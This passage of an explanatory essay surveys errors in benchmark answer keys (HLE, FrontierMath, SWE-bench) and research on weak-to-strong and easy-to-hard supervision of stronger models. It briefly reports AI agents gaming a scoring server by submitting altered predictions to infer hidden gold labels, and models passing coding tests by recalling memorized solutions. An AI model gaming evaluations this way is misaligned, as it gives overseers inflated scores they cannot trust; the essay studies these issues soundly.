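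In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, an audit of the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, answer and written solution, and several models attempted each question eight times to help find suspicious ones. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions affected only the written solution, which plays no part in scoring, so the nearly three quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain can't all be counted as errors in the key.

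Some of the faults were human mistakes. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked what fraction of the drafted words the larger model would accept if the two models were identical. In theory the answer is exactly 1, but the key's answer was "less than 1" because its author was thinking of tiny numerical differences between graphics chips' matrix multiplication routines. Another key gave the wrong brain location for the damage that causes a paralysis of the eye muscles. Most of the answers that needed fixing were simply wrong (about 70% in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine).

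Other faults made questions ambiguous. Among the questions that the team revised, the most common fault was unclear or contradictory wording in physics and garbled notation in computer science. The experts could not determine whether the answer was right for about two thirds to three quarters of the questions that failed the first check in physics, engineering and the humanities. On those questions, a model's answer that differs from the key may be neither right nor wrong.

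Zhai and colleagues compared scores before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
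| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model scored higher after the revisions, and the ranking on the whole exam stayed the same. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The models' stated confidence also matched their results much better, which suggests that their confident, correct answers had often been marked wrong. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because models helped to pick out suspicious questions and proposed some of the repairs. This may have tilted the new answers towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions.

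FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was reviewed more carefully from the start. Expert mathematicians checked each problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and the corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

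The gap between 5% and 42% is the best sign in these audits that experts overlook each other's mistakes. The second reviewers were specialists looking for errors, and they missed most of what the AI-assisted review later found, though a stricter definition of an error could account for some of the gap. Epoch AI has not published how many of the errors were wrong answers and how many were faulty wording. One known error is a meaningless formula in a public example problem. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the problem's author admitted the fault but objected to calling the whole problem nonsense, because models had apparently found roughly correct approaches anyway.

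Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version and rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set. If most of the errors had changed the correct answer, a model that answered everything correctly would have scored well below 87% on the old version.

The many errors in HLE and FrontierMath left the model rankings almost intact. A faulty key reverses a ranking only if some models match its errors much more often than others do. The ImageNet models could learn such errors because they had trained on labels with the same kinds of errors as the test. The models tested on HLE and FrontierMath presumably had little chance to learn the mistakes of individual question writers, so they all lost points on roughly the same questions.

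### Tests that reject working code

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automatic tests that the model's code must pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, along with the tests the projects' developers wrote for their own solutions. OpenAI selected the 500 in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI wanted to know why the best scores had stalled at around 80% by early 2026.

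OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of all 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task's tests, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out, such as solutions to two other bugs that the original developers had fixed at the same time.

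These faults come from reusing tests, whereas the mistakes in the HLE key come from false beliefs about the right answer. The developers wrote their tests to check one particular solution, and the benchmark's makers used them to judge all possible solutions, so a correct solution can fail because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`. Discarding the 82 faulty tasks leaves 418 of the 500, so a model that solved every sound task but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%.

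Models can exceed that limit by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced a parameter required by the tests but not by the task description. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original solutions or task descriptions from memory. Memorizing solutions raises a model's score, as does copying a supervisor's errors when the test labels contain them.

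OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Memory could explain some of these passes, and lax tests that accept incomplete solutions could explain others. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

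### Errors on which the model and the key agree

Lax tests are easy to miss because most of these audits began with a disagreement. Northcutt and colleagues flagged images on which a model preferred another label, Ballon and colleagues compared two graders, and OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Starting with disagreements saves effort because when a model and a key truly conflict, at least one of them is wrong. But an error they share produces no disagreement and goes unchecked. OpenAI's first audit left out the 362 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it could not catch any lax tests among them that the engineers had missed in 2024.

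The number of errors an audit finds therefore depends on which model is used to search for them. In the worked example, the key has 300 errors. An auditor who reviewed every disagreement between the key and the true-rule model would find 270 of them. With the copying model, the auditor would find 15 and might conclude that the key was 98.5% correct. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that models' errors become more similar as the models improve.

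Northcutt and colleagues are the only auditors here who measured how many errors their search had missed. Experts examined 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the search had not flagged, one from each category, and spent over a minute on each, compared with the crowd workers' five seconds. They judged 16% of them mislabelled. Because the search had left 89% of the photographs unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. Most of the additional errors were photographs to which two labels applied, and only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs had a single clearly better label.

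Zhai and colleagues came closest to avoiding the problem on HLE, because their experts reviewed every question and did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. But experts can share a question writer's misconception, as the early reviews of FrontierMath suggest.

Audits that start from disagreements also tend to push scores up. Each correction that an auditor confirms gives the model a point back, while the shared errors that would cost it points stay in the key. A higher score on a revised benchmark is good evidence that the old key held models back, but it can still overstate their true accuracy. (Rechecking only the disagreements biases accuracy estimates in general, even when every recheck is right.)

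Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong and that people get wrong too. If the question's author had made the same mistake, the model's answer would have matched the answer key, and an auditor looking for disagreements between the two would have had no reason to check the question.

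## Experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one

In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor is a small model that is much less accurate than people, so ordinary human labels can serve as gold labels. In other audits, there is sometimes no source that is clearly more reliable than the answer key. Human labels would also be a poor standard for evaluating a model that outperforms people.

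### The design

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI had pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained to follow instructions. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they followed four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model (train it further on the task) with gold labels for part of the data. This model is the supervisor.
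2. Have the supervisor label a separate part of the data, and fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task.
4. Score all three models against gold labels on test questions and calculate the PGR.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated this procedure with open models. Their supervisor, GPT-2, correctly answered 64.7% of yes-or-no questions based on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The student, Qwen-14B, reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on gold labels. With GPT-2's labels, the student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points over its supervisor, so the PGR is 0.46.

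Gold labels can influence the result even though the student never trains on them. Burns and colleagues checked scores against gold labels many times while developing their methods, so they could have kept methods that scored well by chance. To limit this, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development.

### Results in 2023 and since

The 22 language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. The PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, where the models had to find the first move of a Lichess puzzle, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. The third task was reward modelling, in which a model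 predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, so that developers can use the predictions to train chatbots. The PGR on this task was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

A different method helped on each kind of task. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being sure of its own answer even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, they trained a chain of progressively larger models, each on labels from the one before. In reward modelling, the PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first trained on the text of the replies without seeing which ones people preferred.

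Researchers have since recovered much more of the gap on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.97 on a chat preference task similar to reward modelling, compared with 0.23 for the best of the earlier methods they tuned by hand.

### Human preferences as gold labels

Reward modelling has the problem that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to avoid, because the "gold" labels in Burns and colleagues' data record which reply a human labeller preferred, whether or not the labeller was right. The ceiling model also trains on these preferences, so a PGR of 1 means that the student predicts labellers' choices as well as a model trained directly on them. That score can't show that the student judges replies better than people do. The same applies to the chat preference result of 0.97.

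Some of the language tasks also rely on human opinion, including one that uses the two-category film-review data for which Xu and colleagues estimated annotators' accuracy. Errors in such labels matter less here because the supervisors are so much less accurate than the annotators. The stronger model's lead over its supervisor is real if it exceeds twice the error rate of the gold labels, so the 13.2-point gain on SciQ would be real as long as fewer than 6.6% of those labels were wrong. This margin for error shrinks as supervisors approach human accuracy.

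### What supervisor labels would have hidden

On all three kinds of task, Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they must have been copying some of its errors. If the test had used the supervisor's labels, those copied errors would have been scored as correct answers.

In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Developers commonly stop training when accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with gold labels gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with the supervisor's labels,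 and 15 points higher than training to the end. In reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the stopping point that scores best on a noisy test does so partly by chance.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against training for too long on weak labels. But a developer who has only those labels can't see when true accuracy starts to fall.

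The confidence loss lowered agreement between student and supervisor, mostly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the gold labels more often than with the supervisor's labels it had trained on. A developer scoring against the supervisor's labels would have seen only the drop in agreement, and might well have discarded the best method for the language tasks.

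Larger students would have looked worse too, because they copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where larger models matched more of the key's errors. One possible reason is that the language models were fine-tuned only briefly, so they had little time to learn the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit smaller models' mistakes when data is limited. They expect that with unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning would produce perfect copying and a PGR of zero.

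Another experiment suggests that students' activations contain more correct information than their answers do. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict gold labels on some of the language tasks. On the original model, the probe was right 72% of the time. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, clearly better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning on gold labels gave 82%. Training on faulty labels made the true answers easier to extract, although training the probe still required gold labels.

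### Equal error rates, different errors

Burns and colleagues next asked whether the kind of error matters when the number of errors stays the same. They began with a simplified version of the SciQ task, in which supervisor and student were both linear probes on the same language model. The supervisor could use only some of the model's internal features and the student could use all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. The student did little better than the supervisor, and its rate of agreement with the supervisor was far higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

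They then replaced the supervisor's labels with gold labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate. These errors had no pattern to copy, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

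The next experiment used full fine-tuning on the language tasks. For each task, Burns and colleagues compared a real weak model's labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They made these sets by flipping gold labels on:

- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence.

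The PGR varied widely between these sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first, then began to copy the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned to copy them much faster, because length is an easy pattern to learn.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the model thought. Nothing else changed, including the student's knowledge and the labels' error rate. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 (± 0.003). With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108), although the method still helped on several tasks.

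*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why a student sometimes corrects its supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is a rule that labels any text containing "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative. A student that looks only at individual words can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences tends to give similar texts the same label. To copy a mistake on one text, it would have to mislabel many similar texts that the rule got right, which would raise its training loss. The theorems therefore assume that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and that the student treats neighbours alike.

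Random errors easily meet the first condition. A misconception that affects every question on a topic may not, because the questions similar to a mislabelled one are mislabelled too. When the prompt contains the supervisor's verdict, the student can fit all the labels without learning anything about the subject.

The same supervisor error can harm one student and not another. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind that the student can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes a related argument that the errors passed on to the student depend on how far the two models' internal representations overlap. In both accounts, a supervisor's error rate is not enough to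 predict how well its student will do.

### From weak models to human supervisors

Results from small-model supervisors may not carry over to human supervisors. A person and a small model could each be wrong on 30% of questions and still produce students with very different PGRs, because the PGR would depend on how easily the student could predict each supervisor's errors. The closest that Burns and colleagues came to testing human error was using the mistakes of a small model.

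Burns and colleagues worry that future models will find human errors easier to copy, a problem they call "imitation saliency", and they warn that it may make their results too optimistic. If they are right, the PGR with human supervisors could be much closer to the 0.002 from the test that put the supervisor's verdicts in the prompt. But that test is a worst case, because a real student would have to infer a person's verdict from the question and would sometimes get it wrong. They propose a more direct check in which young schoolchildren label questions for a strong model.

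Their other caveat is "pretraining leakage", meaning that a student may already have read human-level answers to questions like those in the test. For example, GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly included simple science questions similar to SciQ's. The supervisor then only has to prompt the student to use knowledge it learned from people. A model that outperforms people would need knowledge that no one had written down, which may be harder to draw out with weak labels.

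As a partial reply, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on ImageNet photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. Burns and colleagues trained only a linear probe on top of each DINO model, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested the results on another 10,000.

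| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with gold labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The DINO students could not have memorized the correct categories in pretraining, so leakage does not explain their gains. ImageNet's labels contain many errors, but if anything these should have favored AlexNet, which had trained on labels of the same kind while the DINO models had not. The experiment provides little evidence about imitation saliency, since the DINO models had no more practice at predicting AlexNet than the language models had at predicting small language models. People could also still give the answers, even if the students had never seen them.

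Whether a language model outperforms its supervisor depends on its pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, using models with about a billion parameters as supervisors. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later checkpoints did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off. Students also did better when a linear probe could read the answer more accurately from the pretrained model.

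This supports the idea that weak labels mainly draw out what a student has already learned. But we can't tell how much of that is general understanding and how much is remembered human judgments, because more pretraining supplies more of both. Yao and colleagues also scored their students on preference data about helpful and harmless replies, so we can't tell from their results whether any student judged better than the source of those preferences.

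### Choosing which weak labels to trust

If copied errors hold students back, training only on labels that are likely to be right should help. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each category on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that discarding wrong labels can also leave a poorer set of questions and weaken students on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and reached a PGR of up to 1 with some models on two mathematics benchmarks.

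Using several supervisors can help if the student learns which ones to weight more heavily. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student adjusted each supervisor's weight during training. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any information about their accuracy.

Lang, Huang and Li trained a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this method raised the PGR from 0.46 to 0.65 on SciQ, but only from 0.04 to 0.15 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The confidence loss gave a PGR of −0.11 on BoolQ, meaning that student was less accurate than GPT-2, but it reached 0.33 with a stronger supervisor. Lang,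 Huang and Li scored all these students against gold labels, and they trained the classifier on gold labels from other datasets.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also rely on gold labels from elsewhere. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is correct, then keep only the labels the network rates highest. In general-knowledge tests with eight students, training on the kept labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on gold labels for five students, better for one and worse for two.

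They report "recovery", which resembles PGR but measures each gain from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's. This choice of baseline makes a large difference, as the table shows for OLMo2-7B, whose supervisor scored 43.1%. The PGR values are calculated from the same accuracies as recovery.

| Training of the student | True accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 0% | 0.72 |
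| Weak labels chosen at random | 69.3% | 48% | 0.85 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 73.7% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Gold labels | 73.8% | 100% | 1.00 |

The student would have had a PGR of 0.72 without training, because it was already far better than its supervisor. A high PGR therefore shows that a student outperforms its supervisor, but not that it learned much from the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues saw a more extreme case in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

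In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that students trained on weak labels could outperform students trained on gold labels. Their largest student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted weak labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of gold labels, so the score of a model trained on gold labels is evidently not an upper limit for students. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student solved 43.6% after training on the trusted puzzles with gold labels.

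The remaining half-point may reflect errors in the gold labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, to check trusted moves that the puzzle key marked as wrong. Stockfish often rated these moves above the key's move, and 66.1% of them led to a forced win. The researchers scored their students against the same key, so some of the student moves marked as wrong were probably good too.

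The PGR of 0.97 came from a search that relied heavily on gold labels. Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours. One of their methods estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies from question to question and uses the estimates to correct the labels. Another keeps the examples whose weak labels are easiest to predict from the student's internal representations. If the supervisor's errors are predictable, this method could favor mislabeled examples.

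The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the gold label from whether the PGR rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test. Even when agents use it honestly, the server needs gold labels, and nobody could build such a server for a task beyond human ability.

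Wen and colleagues also applied the finished methods to new tasks, which was a fairer test. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in checking mathematical answers and 0.47 in checking code, about twice the best hand-tuned result on code. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. They then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using data on which replies people found helpful. Accuracy rose by half a point, within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of asking the model for its preferences gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

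## Experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones with known answers

Easy-to-hard experiments avoid the faulty labels of weak-to-strong experiments by training the model only on questions the supervisor can label well. They then test the model on hard questions with known answers, which stand in for questions nobody can label.

The training labels contain no supervisor errors for the student to copy, but the student could still learn to answer as the supervisor would, because the supervisor also answers the easy problems correctly.

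### Nearly as good as training on hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used four sets of questions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. ARC has school science questions for grades 3 to 8. They took high-school and college questions in mathematics, computing and the sciences from MMLU. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

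The experiments measured question difficulty in seven ways: by school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly models of about 7 billion parameters predicted the answer. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, but models' accuracy fell as questions got harder on almost all of them.

The main model was Llama-2-70b, and the results were similar for most of the others. Hase and colleagues trained it by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, by fitting a linear probe, or by light fine-tuning on 160 examples. They then calculated the supervision gap recovered (SGR) from three accuracies, all on hard questions:

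SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. With solved examples in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset.

| Dataset | Measure of hardness | Hard test questions | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 1,588 | 96% (± 10) |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 1,588 | 100% (± 20) |
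| ARC | Expert rating | 1,588 | 98% (± 36) |
| MMLU | High school or college | 603 | 97% (± 59) |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 333 | 79% (± 60) |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 427 | 72% (± 93) |

Only some of the ARC figures are precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, so easy examples may not have helped at all on that dataset. The ratio is unstable partly because training made only a modest difference. Ten randomly chosen examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8% on the MMLU questions, and from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC.

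Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy and hard examples do this about equally well. But the SGR was lower when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions was larger. On college questions, it was 74% with 8th-grade science examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones.

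The SGR compares a model with its own untrained version, while the performance gap recovered (PGR) compares it with its supervisor. So an SGR of 100% doesn't show that a model outperforms anyone. Llama-2-70b scored 56.8% on the MMLU questions, far below the 89.8% that Hase and colleagues cite as an estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU.

### Wrong labels in training but not in the test

Hase and colleagues also tested whether easy or hard training data is better when people make more mistakes labelling hard questions. They mislabelled a share of the easy MMLU training questions and twice that share of the hard ones, then trained a linear probe on each set. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, the probe trained on easy questions did better on the hard test.

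The test questions kept their original answers. If the supervisor had labelled the test too, with 20% of the labels wrong, the result would have depended on the kind of error. Suppose the errors are random and each question has four options. A model that answers wrongly then matches a wrong key one time in three, and its score is:

A = e/3 + a(1 − 4e/3)

Random errors leave the ranking unchanged, as on a two-choice test. They also leave the SGR unchanged, because it is a ratio of differences. But if the supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes in the training and test labels, the model trained on hard questions can learn those mistakes. The invented figures below show a possible result.

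| | True accuracy | Score, random errors in key | Score, errors learned from hard training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Trained on easy questions | 60% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Trained on hard questions | 56% | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| SGR | 167% | 167% | 44% |

In the last column, the test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 200 of them. The model trained on hard questions correctly answers 500 of the 800 questions where the key is right, and repeats the key's mistake on 100 of the 200 where it is wrong. It scores 9 points higher than the model trained on easy questions, although it is 4 points less accurate. A tester using this key would conclude that the faulty hard labels made better training data.

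### Chess puzzles beyond the training range

Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result in chess. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy Lichess puzzles, varying the maximum rating from 800 to 1300. Across all test puzzles, these models did better than the same models without fine-tuning. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more, the fine-tuned models did about the same or slightly worse. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed this.

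Easy examples might have helped less here than in Hase and colleagues' experiments because of the amount of training. Most of the chess models trained on 50,000 puzzles, which could have fitted them much more closely to whatever works on easy puzzles than ten examples in a prompt would. The difficulty measures might also explain the difference. Puzzle ratings measure difficulty more directly than school grades do, because they are based on people's failures to solve the puzzles, while a college-level question can be simple. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

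On language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. With the number of training examples fixed and all the labels correct, allowing harder examples into the training set generally raised accuracy, though small models got worse when the examples were too hard for them. A supervisor who can label only easy questions therefore tends to produce a less accurate model, even without making mistakes.

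Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by this measure did well. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though their extra context can make them easier for a small model. A noisy measure of difficulty leaves some hard questions in the "easy" set, so a model can appear to generalize further than it does.

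### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty (β) and each test-taker's ability (θ) together:

Probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

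One study sorted each of six datasets into ten equal-sized groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains from training shrank as the test group's difficulty moved further from the training group's, and accuracy sometimes fell below the untrained model's. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth helped on nearby groups but not on the harder half. On ARC, training on any group made almost no difference to the others, which leaves little or no accuracy gap for easy data to recover. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues also note that easy training data works less well when hard questions differ too much from easy ones.

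Kordi and colleagues found little relation between these difficulty estimates and human measures. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on the MATH benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models (−0.28). Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization, because a set of questions that people call hard can contain many that are easy for models.

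A human supervisor most needs the model to do well on questions that people get wrong. If the questions that are hard for people are nearly unrelated to those that are hard for models, people can correctly label many model-hard questions, and training on those may be enough for the model to answer the human-hard ones. This could explain Hase and colleagues' high SGRs without contradicting Kordi and colleagues' results. It would help human supervisors, but success on human-hard questions would be little evidence of whether a model can generalize beyond what models already find easy.

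When difficulty is measured from models' results, questions with a wrong answer key can look hard, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam. If 3% of a dataset's keys are wrong and all of those questions end up in the hardest tenth, 30% of the keys in that tenth are wrong. Some of the poor results on the hardest questions could therefore come from wrong keys. School grade levels don't have this problem, since a wrong key doesn't change a question's grade level.

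### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Since 2025, many studies of the difficulty of training problems have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Rewarding a model on hard problems requires knowing their answers, so comparing training on easy problems with training on hard ones shows how much performance would be lost if the supervisor could check only easy answers.

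In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on easy or hard problems from MATH and measured how many test problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |

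Training on easy problems reduced the range of problems that the model could solve at all, while training on hard ones slightly increased it on two of the three tests. Longer training on hard problems made the model worse at easy ones, but it solved more of the problems that the original model never could. This measure counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds, so it doesn't show how often the model's usual answer is right.

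Training on easy tasks also did worse in *Chart-RL* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about charts. Easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while hard tasks raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. The SGR formula would give about −7% and −10%, although these benchmarks are not limited to hard questions. For code, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B did better on medium and hard tests after training on medium problems than after training on easy ones. Training on hard problems was much slower because the model solved too few of them to get regular rewards.

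Other results are more favorable to easy data. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on easy tasks beat training on hard ones by 1.3 points on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, and training on easy tasks followed by hard ones did better than either. On household tasks in AlfWorld, however, hard training gave a small model an 8.7-point advantage over easy training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training on grade-school problems with training on extremely hard ones. The average scores were within two points of each other, though a mixture of difficulties was usually better. In that study, a teacher model guided the student's own attempts, so the training signal didn't depend on an answer key for the easy problems.

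*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems. When the experimenters expressed the same procedure in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative. Training on easy examples may therefore transfer well to larger versions of the same problem but poorly to hard problems that look different.

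Nguyen, Kordi and their colleagues trained models that are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Larger models could generalize further, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### Features that stand out more than truth

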